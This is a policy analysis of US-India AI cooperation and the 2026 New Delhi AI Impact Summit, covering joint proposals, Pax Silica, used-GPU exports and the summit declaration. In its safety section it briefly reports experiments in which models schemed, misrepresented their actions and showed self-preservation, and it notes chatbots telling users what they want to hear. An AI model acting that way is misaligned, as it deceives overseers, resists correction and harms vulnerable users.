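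The State Department sounded a little more flexible by June. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, told an Atlantic Council audience that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes him as saying the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. This left room to cooperate with India, which had just made binding rules on deepfakes.

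The next day, 2 June, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system for the government to see powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing, but later that month the government showed it was willing to use compulsion in a particular case when it restricted Anthropic's models.

Abroad, Washington kept to agreements with chosen partners, such as its joint statement on AI with India. Later in June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach. It took part in the UN dialogue in July only at working level, and its representative talked mainly about adoption, growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. By December 2026 the administration was more willing to acknowledge the dangers of AI than in New Delhi, but it still preferred voluntary arrangements and opposed heavy regulation.

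### Have the summits abandoned safety?

Critics of the summits say that governments stopped focusing on the most dangerous AI systems just as those systems became more capable. Dario Amodei complained after the Paris summit about the lack of urgency. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar said on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast in April 2026 that people still did not take some risks seriously enough, especially loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. He pointed to experiments in which models schemed, misrepresented what they were doing and showed signs of self-preservation. His concern about safety is unlikely to reflect hostility to the summit, since he does not want to slow AI down and defends India's decision to raise development questions.

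Later evidence supports him. The UN's scientific panel reported in July that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel and the International AI Safety Report both found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

Defenders of the New Delhi agenda answer that AI mostly harms people when someone deploys it, so a summit about deployment is also about safety. Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, contrasted American and Chinese discussions of superintelligence with India's focus on adoption and public benefit in The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). Good evidence also supports this view. The UN panel documented links between severe mental health problems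 and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. A medical system that works in English but fails in Tamil could also hurt patients, even if its developers control it well.

Access can improve safety too. According to the UN panel, the divide between countries comes from unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access to it. A government without skilled staff or computing power has to rely on a foreign company's assurance that a system is safe. Helping such governments build their own expertise would make it easier for them to spot problems.

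But wider access doesn't make a model safe, and it exposes more people to any dangerous flaw the model has. Kwatra's broader definition is reasonable as long as it adds deployment harms to the older concerns, and he did say that safety was still central. He did not explain what India would do about the risks that had brought governments to Bletchley Park.

Even Kratsios's own speech gives little support to his stronger claim that a focus on safety cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. The two other barriers he named for those countries were shortages of finance and technical skill, which safety rules don't cause.

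The critics are right that safety is no longer the purpose of the summits, but the summits have not dropped it. One of the seven working groups dealt with safety, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* lists safety and testing among the main themes of the discussions in New Delhi. The declaration also touches on security, though only in voluntary terms.

That change came more from what governments want than from any discovery that the risks were small. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its July dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

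The Indian government has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. When Vaishnaw argued for a law in October, he also urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes. His proposal is closer to the original purpose of the Bletchley Park summit than anything Kwatra suggested at CSIS, and it would involve far fewer countries.

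## What US-India cooperation was proposed on Capitol Hill, and what came of it?

Speakers at the 15 January Senate event presented India as a huge market for American AI and as a partner in making supply chains safer. They also discussed proposals that two of the organisers, ORF America and SCSP, published the next month as the Compact report. During 2026 India signed four joint texts on AI and supply chains with the United States, three of them alongside other countries. The texts overlap with several of the proposals but create almost none of the joint bodies and programmes the two organisations wanted.

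### The case for India

ORF America's summary of the event attributes the arguments to the panel as a whole. The speakers pointed to India's digital public infrastructure, which Kwatra also cited at CSIS two weeks later. They also said that India's AI market would grow to $130 billion, and that India was the second-largest hub of generative AI start-ups and had the second-largest user base for most American AI applications. The summary gives no sources for these claims and no year for the market forecast.

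The $130 billion figure probably comes from Fortune Business Insights, a market research company. It estimated India's AI market at $13.05 billion in 2025 and forecast $130.63 billion by 2032, which means growth of 39% a year. Digital Watch's *India’s AI market set to surge to over $130 billion by 2032* carries a nearly identical forecast of $131.31 billion. But the two forecasts start from 2024 estimates that differ by about a quarter, $9.51 billion and $7.63 billion, so their agreement about 2032 is not very reassuring. BCG's *India AI Leap* forecasts $17 billion by 2027, while Fortune Business Insights' growth rate would give about $25 billion that year.

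The claim about start-ups comes from Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, which counted more than 890 generative AI start-ups by mid-2025. That was 3.7 times as many as before and put India second to the United States by number of companies. India looks much weaker by funding. Its generative AI start-ups had raised $990 million in total, according to Nasscom, less than 2% of the $54 billion raised worldwide. About 83% of the Indian start-ups make applications, many of which presumably run on other companies' models.

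The evidence on users is good for ChatGPT, and *India's AI Market Set to Surge to USD 131 Billion by 2032* (2026) also ranks India second by that measure. Anthropic said the same of its Claude models in 2025. The claim about "most American AI applications" is therefore plausible but unproven. User numbers are also a poor guide to revenue in India, because in 2025 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all gave millions of Indians free access to paid subscriptions. These figures suggest that Indians are keen to use AI, but not yet that they will pay much for it.

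The speakers also argued on security grounds that the two countries should resist the "weaponization of supply chains", in which a government uses its control of an essential material or part to pressure others. China had done this in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

### Where the proposals came from

The proposals grew out of a dialogue that ORF America and SCSP launched on 3 June 2025 at SCSP's technology fair in Washington. More than 60 people from government, business, universities and civil society took part, according to ORF America (2025). The organisers wanted to help carry out TRUST, a technology initiative Trump and Modi had announced that February.

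A second session in New Delhi from 11 to 13 November was also an official pre-summit event. ORF America's *Second U.S.-India AI and Technology Dialogue meets in Delhi* (2025) describes how participants revised the organisers' draft recommendations. Krishnan, of India's IT ministry, asked for more work with American companies on data centres. Kenneth Juster, a former US ambassador to India who co-chaired the dialogue, called the tensions between the countries a temporary bump.

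Indian participants were less relaxed. SCSP's *The U.S.–India AI Moment* (2025) reports that the first message the American visitors heard was that "a degree of trust had been broken". Tariffs had made people in New Delhi doubt whether Washington was a reliable partner. Participants supported joint rules on intellectual property, for example, only if the rules protected commercial interests and did not burden one side more than the other.

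Some participants had a stake in the results. The other co-chair, Mathew Oommen, heads Jio Platforms, part of the Reliance group, which plans to spend heavily on data centres. Contributors included an employee of AMD, an American AI chipmaker, and people from the US embassy and India's summit secretariat. These participants gave the organisers practical knowledge and direct access to officials, but their involvement makes the report less independent than an academic study.

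The result was the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, which draws on four days of meetings with more than 120 experts. Its name is easily confused with the two governments' own COMPACT, a broader initiative on defence, trade and technology that Trump and Modi launched in February 2025.

### The 18 recommendations

ORF America and SCSP sorted their recommendations into four "pillars":

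- **Applications (four):** a US-India AI coalition; shared warnings about cyberattacks; a portal through which American companies could add security services to India's digital public infrastructure; and AI in defence talks and exercises.
- **Infrastructure (five):** a programme to export American and Indian AI systems together; coordinated semiconductor policies; joint financing; a single office in India for permits; and a supply of used American chips.
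- **Talent (four):** a yearly forecast of the AI workers both countries need; a shared certificate for AI skills; a network of training centres and apprenticeships; and a fund for joint research.
- **Policy (five):** a standards council; rules for sharing datasets; an agreement on intellectual property; a campaign to increase public trust in AI; and a website explaining both countries' regulations.

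The AI coalition is the most ambitious proposal. The US commerce secretary and India's IT minister would chair it, with senior officials, technology companies and national laboratories as members. It would choose useful applications, such as weather forecasting or diagnosis in rural clinics, then run pilot projects and promote the successful ones in other countries. In November the participants had discussed a working group to coordinate the many existing US-India forums, a looser arrangement that would have been easier to set up.

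The joint financing would come from four public institutions: the US International Development Finance Corporation, the export-import banks of both countries, and India's National Investment and Infrastructure Fund. They would lend together and take on some of the risk, to make private investors more willing to finance data centres and power supplies. ORF America and SCSP did not propose an amount. They wanted the institutions to first find out where private money was lacking, which is sensible because large companies had already promised so much.

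The standards council would join the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with the Bureau of Indian Standards. Each year it would choose areas where the countries needed common standards, including tests for safety and cybersecurity. In time, each country might accept the other's test results, so companies would not have to test the same product twice. This could solve Bili's problem of conflicting rules, at least between these two countries. But the immediate benefit would be small, because neither country had a general requirement to test AI systems before release.

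For talent certification, a binational group would agree on the skills that an AI worker needs, and an independent body in each country would award certificates, in the hope that employers in both countries would recognise them. ORF America and SCSP also suggested connecting the certificates to visa programmes. The biggest obstacle to the plan is the $100,000 fee that the Trump administration imposed in September 2025 on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. Most of these visas go to Indians, and a certificate would do little to help those whose prospective employers won't pay the fee.

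The defence proposal would put AI on the agenda of the two countries' regular ministerial talks and set joint challenges for their military innovation agencies. The armed forces would then try out AI for uses including surveillance, logistics, cyber warfare and targeting in exercises they already hold, such as Yudh Abhyas between the armies and the naval exercise Malabar. Exercises are a relatively safe place to test whether two countries' systems work together. But the recommendation sets no conditions for human control over targeting, the use where a mistake could do the most harm.

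### Used American chips for India

The most unusual recommendation was for American companies to sell India their used GPUs. ORF America and SCSP suggested refurbished Nvidia A100s and H100s that were three to five years old. India would use them to run smaller language models for purposes such as education and farming. The sellers would earn something from ageing equipment, and India would pay less than it would for new chips.

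Memory largely determines which models an old chip can run. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learned during training, and each usually takes up two bytes. Seven billion parameters therefore need about 14 GB. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB.

| Model size | Bytes per parameter | Memory needed | Fits on one 80 GB A100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2 | 14 GB | Yes |
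| 70 billion parameters | 2 | 140 GB | No |
| 70 billion, quantised | 0.5 | 35 GB | Yes |

The spare memory is useful too, because the chip has to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress. With Llama 2 7B, a model Meta released in 2023, these take about 2 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. One A100 would have 66 GB left after loading the model, enough for about 30 such conversations at once. Newer models tend to need less memory per conversation. Two A100s together could hold the 70-billion-parameter model without quantising it, but with only 20 GB to spare.

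The chips are therefore good enough for the purpose. Small models have also improved a great deal since Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so an old chip can now do more than when it was new.

Electricity is the main running cost, and old chips use more of it for the same work. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second and draws up to 400 watts. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion of the same kind and draws 1,000 watts. Matching one B200 would take about seven A100s, which would use 2,800 watts. At nine US cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a business in India pays, the extra 1,800 watts would cost about $1,400 a year, plus the cost of more cooling.

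That is affordable if the used chips are cheap, since a new top-end GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. It is a bigger drawback where the grid can supply only limited power, because a data centre full of A100s would do about a third of the work of one full of B200s on the same connection. American owners who are short of power have a good reason to replace their old chips, and Indian buyers of those chips would have the same problem.

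Reliability is harder to judge because there is little public data on old GPUs. Even new ones fail fairly often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days caused by faults in the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would be affected in a year if each fault involved a different chip. Used chips might do better, because the weakest have already failed, or worse, because of wear. Either way, failures would matter less in the proposed use, because a chip that runs a small model by itself can fail without affecting the others, whereas a single failure can stop thousands of chips that are training one large model together.

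The age limit also restricts supply. When the report came out in February 2026, the first A100s were more than five years old and the first H100s were just over three. Most H100s went into data centres in 2023 and 2024, so India could expect most of its supply between 2026 and 2029. A programme that took several years to set up would miss much of it.

India's import rules could cause that sort of delay. The government restricts imports of many kinds of second-hand electronics, partly to keep out electronic waste. ORF America and SCSP suggested that the prime minister's office set up a working group to design new rules with a deadline, and begin with a pilot project. They also argued that the trade would reduce waste. It would give the chips a longer life, but India would eventually have to dispose of them.

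The United States would also have to permit the trade. The US government first restricted the sale of A100s and H100s to China in 2022, and it would want to be sure that Indian buyers did not resell them there. One large data centre is easier to check than thousands of second-hand processors in colleges and government offices.

Raja Mohan (2026), a scholar of Indian foreign policy at the National University of Singapore, recalls a more direct restriction in *India and the United States*. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put India in the second of three tiers of countries and capped the number of GPUs it could import. Raja Mohan argues that this made it harder for India to train large models. The cap can hardly have done so, because the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. But it showed Indian officials how quickly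 an American government could change the terms of access.

### Rivalry with China or AI for everyone?

The Compact report's case for cooperation rests heavily on competition with China. Its foreword includes the warning that "techno-authoritarians are on the march", which a footnote in ORF America's PDF version traces to a 2023 *Foreign Policy* article by Samir Saran and Ylli Bajraktari, the presidents of ORF and SCSP. The AI coalition would use India's standing in the Global South to steer other countries away from "adversarial alternatives", which mostly means Chinese technology. After the November meeting, SCSP argued even more directly that India could help America balance against China, though it might not join a military response in the South China Sea.

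At CSIS, Kwatra wanted AI to be easily accessible to people everywhere, and Bili wanted public-interest projects that more countries could join. Both saw people in developing countries as lacking a technology, while ORF America and SCSP also saw them as customers whom China might win first.

The two arguments support many of the same measures, including cheap computing power, AI for farmers and rural clinics, and wide use of India's digital public infrastructure. The speakers on the Senate panel combined the two arguments when they complained that rich countries had marginalised the Global South in setting standards. Twelve days later, the Stimson Center held an event, with the Indian embassy's support, that covered "democratizing AI" as a subject for US-India collaboration.

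Indian diplomats also changed the emphasis to suit the audience. In late June Kwatra spoke at a Washington roundtable on chips and AI, held by the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum (USISPF), a business group. The audience included officials from the US departments of commerce and energy, according to USISPF (2026). Prokerala's *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026) quotes him as saying the countries could build "trusted, resilient technology ecosystems". In American policy, "trusted" usually means free of Chinese control.

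The aims of giving everyone access to AI and beating China conflict when the cheapest or most convenient technology is Chinese. Several Chinese companies let anyone download their models for free, and Indian developers already use DeepSeek's. A poor country that wants to widen access has every reason to use these models, but its choice would be a defeat for the effort to beat China. American companies could resolve the conflict by offering something better at a similar price, but the US government could not do so by telling countries what to avoid.

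India has so far avoided choosing. The same week it welcomed China's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration, it joined an American-led group meant to reduce dependence on China. Raja Mohan sees no contradiction, because in his reading India used the summit for diplomacy on global AI governance and its partnership with the United States to build its own capabilities. He is probably right, though that means "AI for everyone" described only half of India's policy.

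### Strategic autonomy

Strategic autonomy is India's long-standing policy of staying free to choose partners case by case and avoiding formal alliances. In technology, the policy grew out of bad experiences such as the United States' refusal in the 1980s to sell India one of its most powerful supercomputers. India then set up a programme to build its own.

The White House has adopted some of the same language. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that countries should seek strategic autonomy and adopt AI quickly rather than try to make everything themselves. ORF America similarly concluded from the November dialogue that, despite calls for "sovereign AI", countries need foreign partners for investment, know-how and scale. SCSP added that India should complement American infrastructure, not copy it. This is reasonable advice on costs, but it comes from organisations in the United States, which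 would be the supplier.

Raja Mohan also supports closer ties, arguing that no other partner can offer India as much computing power, scientific research or private innovation, and that the United States needs Indian engineers and the Indian market in return. *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (Arab News, 2026) cites an expert who saw membership of the US-led group as a chance for India to help shape the global AI order.

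Indian officials nonetheless wanted protection against a sudden loss of access, and they raised this with the Americans in Washington in June 2026 (Patel, 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). Krishnan said afterwards there was an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance."

The assurance was weak. Krishnan was describing something American officials had mentioned in a meeting, and the joint statement India signed the same week contains no such promise. That same month, Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Krishnan also said India should not depend too much on any one country or source of supply. He said the Americans agreed, presumably with China in mind, but the principle also applies to the United States.

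Cooperation could increase India's autonomy by helping it find other sources of the minerals and electronic parts it now buys from China. But it would also make India more dependent on the United States for advanced chips and models, which have fewer alternative suppliers. Whether that is a good exchange for India depends largely on how often Washington uses its power to cut off supplies.

### What the governments agreed

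India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, on 20 February 2026, the last day of the New Delhi summit. The State Department had launched the group in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Israel. Its members want to secure everything an AI data centre depends on, from minerals and energy to finished chips. Raja Mohan stresses the materials at the start of the chain, such as quartz and polysilicon, which manufacturers turn into the silicon wafers used for chips. China dominates much of the refining.

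Sergio Gor, the US ambassador to India, called India's entry into Pax Silica strategic and essential, as quoted by Roy (2026) in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*. Asianet Newsable's *US hails India joining Pax Silica initiative to secure AI future* reports that he described a choice between innovation in Bangalore and Silicon Valley and innovation in "surveillance states". He made this argument, which was also the Compact report's, at a summit whose hosts preferred to talk about inclusion.

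On the same day the two governments announced the US-India AI Opportunity Partnership. Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement* (2026) reprints the text, which has three priorities:

1. The countries will favour regulation that encourages innovation and investment.
2. They will cooperate on energy, critical minerals, skilled workers and semiconductors, through Pax Silica.
3. They will support private investment, including in data centres, and cooperate on access to processors for AI.

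The language is enthusiastic but commits the two governments to little. They "aim", "seek" and "intend" to act, but set no budget or deadline and create no new institution. They wanted to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" and described failure to lead in AI as "a significant risk facing the free world", which NDTV overstated as the greatest risk to democratic societies. Despite the promise on regulation, India remained free to prepare an AI law, and did so later in the year.

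The United States also promoted its American AI Exports Program at the summit. The program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, sells other countries complete packages of American technology, from chips and servers to models and applications. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced that the packages could now include products from a partner country's leading AI companies. He also announced new financing from several US agencies, a fund at the World Bank, and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers to help with public services. These offers were open to US partners in general. They could benefit Indian companies such as Sarvam, but India would have to compete for them.

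Talks continued in Washington in April, when India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, agreed to focus on AI and critical minerals, according to Onmanorama's *India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica* (2026).

On 8 May ORF America and SCSP held a public forum in Washington with USISPF and a private foundation. ORF America's *The U.S.-India AI and Emerging Technology Forum* (2026) lists more than $65 billion of investment by American companies in Indian data centres, and more than $20.5 billion that Indian companies had announced in the United States, mainly in pharmaceuticals, AI and manufacturing. The $65 billion is again a total of pledges and probably includes Amazon's other spending. The organisers concluded that private companies, not governments, were making the main investment decisions. That is a fair point,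 and it weakens the case for some of the bodies they had proposed in February.

At a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, 35 countries, including India, supported a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). Pax Silica itself had fewer supporters. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) counted just over 20 after Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined. The United States also announced $50 million in foreign assistance, a scheme called Pax Pass to help AI products move between members, and a training programme with Stanford University. The $50 million is small for so many countries, since a single advanced chip factory costs billions.

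The June *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, borrows much from the February US-India statement but uses calmer language. It leaves out the phrases "paralysis of fear" and "free world", adds workers and communities to those who should benefit, and mentions both open and closed models. These changes probably made it easier for a larger and more varied group to sign. The countries also agreed to explore exporting their "AI stack" together, which goes further than the February text.

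Washington called India a potential "comprehensive partner" in Pax Silica on 26 June, the summit's second day, according to IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). The word "potential" suggests that India, four months after joining, had not yet reached the closest form of cooperation.

On November 15, India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on how to identify two kinds of assets that need protection: sensitive technology that would give a hostile country a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks.

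The signatories proposed five working groups, on regulation, adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs and security. They also want stronger enforcement of national rules against "undue access" to sensitive technology. Their text is the most practical of the four, and it could limit India's autonomy the most if the other members expect India to apply those rules to Chinese companies.

The two countries also discussed AI, data security and intellectual property when an American trade team visited in November. An Indian official told Business Standard that these talks were separate from the trade agreement negotiations (*AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda*, 2026).

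### Which recommendations made progress?

The table compares some of the main recommendations with official action up to December 2026. "No sign" means that neither the February nor the June statement provides for the proposal and that no other step described above amounts to it.

| Recommendation | Closest official action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US-India AI coalition | Ten countries proposed a working group on adopting AI, but there is no body for the two alone | Partly adopted |
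| Joint export of AI systems | The US export programme accepts partners' companies, and 35 countries will explore joint exports | Partly adopted |
| Coordinated semiconductor policies | India joined Pax Silica | Partly adopted |
| Joint financing | The United States created its own financing for AI exports | No sign |
| Used American chips | The February statement covers access to processors, with no mention of used ones | No sign |
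| Talent certification | The statements mention skilled workers in general | No sign |
| Standards council | NIST started its own initiative on standards for AI agents | No sign |
| Intellectual property agreement | Officials discussed the subject in November | No sign |

The table omits defence because the two militaries plan their exercises through separate channels, so progress there is hard to judge from the joint statements. Speakers at the May forum said recent wars had shown the value of further military cooperation on AI and drones, but they announced no exercise of the kind the report describes.

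None of the partial successes is evidence that the Senate event or the Compact report influenced policy. Trump had ordered the export programme six months before the event. News On AIR's *US Views India as Key Partner* (2025) reported that in December 2025, four weeks before the event, Helberg was already calling India a crucial potential partner and planning to attend the New Delhi summit. Officials also took part in the dialogue that produced the recommendations, so the governments could just as easily have influenced the report. The proposals that would have needed something new, such as a joint fund or a trade in used chips, have produced the least.

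## Did the New Delhi summit deliver what the ambassadors promised?

Most of what Kwatra forecast for New Delhi came true. The exhibition drew far more people than the organisers had expected, the programme had more sessions than he had predicted, and Indian developers launched several new AI models. The declaration won more endorsements than any earlier one in the series, but it is not binding and does not contain the words "governance" or "safety". Of the platforms it mentions, a public collection of AI success stories made the fastest early progress.

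Bili had promised less, mainly a large French delegation and joint side events, and France provided both. Kwatra was more specific, and in CSIS's recording he went through each part of what he called a "full-stack AI summit", borrowing a software term for something that covers every layer of a system.

| Kwatra's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| More than 400 exhibitors | Counts range from over 300 to over 850 |
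| Exhibitors from more than 30 countries | Twelve countries had pavilions, and African countries shared another |
| Ten subject areas | Ten |
| About 300 parallel sessions | More than 500 |
| A research symposium | It took place on 18 February |
| A closed meeting between Modi and technology executives | Leading executives came to the summit, but it is unclear what the meeting achieved |
| Perhaps a couple of new Indian models | Four developers launched models |
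| A comprehensive declaration | 90 states, the EU and a UN fund endorsed a voluntary text |

### The exhibition and the crowds

Official forecasts for the exhibition were still changing in the weeks before the summit. On 20 January the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) predicted more than 400 exhibitors and over 150,000 visitors. A day later the bureau issued a new version with more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, and warned that the numbers were tentative. Kwatra used the higher exhibitor figure.

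Counts made afterwards vary even more. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, put the number of exhibitors at over 300. A news report carried by LexisNexis mentions over 400 active booths, and the highest count is more than 850. Some of the difference may be due to small companies sharing a stand. Kwatra's forecast was probably right or too low.

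His claim about the number of countries is harder to check. PIB lists 13 country pavilions in an exhibition of more than 70,000 square metres. Nine belonged to European countries, including Russia, and the others to Australia, Japan, Tajikistan and a group of African countries. France brought 29 companies. Companies from other countries could exhibit without a national pavilion, so the total may well have passed 30. But only two of the 13 pavilions represented the Global South, which India had made the theme of the summit.

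About 250,000 people had registered by the opening day, according to *India's AI Summit Draws 2.5 Lakh Registrations, PM Modi to Inaugurate Expo* (2026). On 20 February, IT minister Vaishnaw put the number of visitors at more than 500,000, as News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026) reported. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, from the IT ministry's e-government division, NeGD, gives final official figures of about 600,000 people in person and over 900,000 views online.

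These totals are about twice the 300,000 that Brookings reported, but both may be right if the official totals count entries rather than people. *Scaling the summit* (2026), an article in Shaastra, a magazine from the engineering university IIT Madras, refers to "footfalls", which usually means entries through the gate. Someone who came on three days would count three times. If 300,000 people came twice on average, that would make 600,000 entries.

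The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reports that the summit had over 500 sessions. On the opening day, the plan was for about 3,250 speakers across the whole summit, or six or seven per session. With around a hundred sessions a day, a delegate could hear only a small part of the discussion.

The summit was cheap for its size. The government told parliament that it had spent 650 million rupees, about $7 million, by 9 March (The Tribune, *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). It earned about 670 million rupees from selling exhibition space (Business Today, *RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026*, 2026). These sales therefore roughly covered the summit's cost, unless large bills arrived after 9 March.

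The number of visitors also caused most of the problems. Entry was free, and Krishnan, of the IT ministry, said the organisers had not limited registration because they never expected so many people. Visitors complained of overcrowding and long queues for food. Some stalls ran out of ingredients, and some reportedly refused digital payments, even though the event advertised UPI. Shaastra compares the start to the confusion of a big Indian wedding, but reports that some order had returned by the second day.

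In the summit's most embarrassing incident, a staff member of Galgotias University, a private university near Delhi, presented a commercially available Chinese robot dog as the university's own creation. The university had to give up its stall after a public outcry, according to *India AI summit*, a DW report by Kapoor (2026). The incident was bad publicity for a country that wanted to show its own technology, but it involved one stand among several hundred.

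### The technology executives

Allen asked Kwatra at CSIS which chief executives would attend, but Kwatra did not name any. He said he hoped for leaders of AI research as well as company heads. He also said some of them would meet Modi privately.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google came to New Delhi, and Modi posed for a group photograph with leading AI executives. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, withdrew hours before his keynote. His foundation said he wanted to keep attention on the summit's priorities, but he was also facing new questions about his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also cancelled. Huang's absence mattered more for the subject of the summit because India's computing plans depend heavily on Nvidia's chips.

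It is unclear what, if anything, Modi and the executives agreed in private. The companies' main public promise was a separate document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers signed it, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the document contains two voluntary commitments:

1. The companies will publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
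2. They will do more to test their systems in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected.

The first promise was easy for some of the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published studies of this kind in 2025. The second could be more valuable to India, because a company that tests its chatbot mainly in English may not notice that in Hindi it gives worse answers or that its safeguards are easier to get around.

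Neither commitment deals with the most dangerous uses of AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies had agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The New Delhi commitments left those promises unchanged.

### The Indian models

Kwatra had said India might launch a couple of its own models at the summit. Four developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, launched models there. The government had shortlisted 12 teams to develop Indian foundation models (large general models that others can adapt), according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*.

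Sarvam's two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, attracted the most attention. The company trained both from scratch, with computing power from the IndiaAI Mission, instead of adapting a foreign model. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model is used for each word. This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model needs 60 GB, so it would fit on one of the used 80 GB chips that ORF America and SCSP wanted to send to India. The larger model needs 210 GB, so it would take three of those chips.

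BharatGen, a publicly funded group of Indian universities, launched a 17-billion-parameter model that also uses a mixture of experts. Gnani specialises in speech.

The new models are designed for Indian languages, and Construction World reports that some beat leading international models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. This is useful in India, where many official records exist only as scans in regional scripts. It does not make the models competitive in programming, mathematics or science, where the leading American and Chinese developers have spent far more.

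India will need many more chips to keep up even in its own languages. Singh and colleagues mention a target of 100,000 GPUs in the national programme by the end of 2026. The programme had about 38,000 at the time of the summit and nearly 40,000 in May, so it would need to add about 60,000 in the last seven months of the year.

### What the declaration contains

The New Delhi Declaration has a section for each of the summit's seven working groups. Each section explains why its subject matters and then mentions one or more documents or platforms. The table shows how the endorsing governments respond to these documents and platforms, based on the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

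| Section | Document or platform | The governments' response |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | A charter on wider access to the basic resources of AI and support for local innovation | "Take note" |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses for others to copy | "Take note" |
| Secure and Trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, with shared tools, tests and good practices, and a guidance note | "Recognize" |
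| Science | A network of research institutions that pool their AI capacity | "Take note" |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and methods | "Take note" |
| Human Capital | Principles for retraining workers and a handbook on workforce development | "Take note" |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a handbook on resilient infrastructure | "Recognize" the principles, "take note" of the handbook |

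The New Delhi Declaration uses "take note" and "we recognize" six times each, and "voluntary" ten times, in fewer than 1,000 words. "Take note" is very weak diplomatic language. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that, in its own documents, the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. A government could therefore endorse the declaration without supporting the charter or joining any of the platforms.

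Most of the declaration's endorsers appear not to have joined the initiatives that accompanied it. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations that endorsed the charter. Twenty-three countries endorsed the principles on retraining, 22 the Trusted AI Commons and 19 the science network. These smaller groups are a better measure of who intended to act. *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability*, by the American consultancy The Asia Group, describes the charter as "committing nations" to expand affordable access. That is an overstatement, because the charter is voluntary and about three-quarters of the declaration's endorsers did not sign it.

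The governments make few promises of their own in the text. They say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity and "remain committed" to their shared aspirations. The text sets no deadline, budget or target, and names no organisation to check on progress.

Jayaraman reported that Kwatra had wanted a comprehensive declaration that reflected all three sutras. The declaration is comprehensive in that it covers subjects ranging from school education to electricity. But it refers to the sutras only in its last sentence, without naming them, and never uses the word "planet".

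### Did governance appear in it?

The text does not mention governance, the subject of Allen's unanswered question to Kwatra, by name. The closest passage is the section on secure and trusted AI, where the governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks" that allow innovation and promote the public interest. The text does not explain what would make a framework appropriate. It also does not use the word "risk", referring instead to "potential security aspects".

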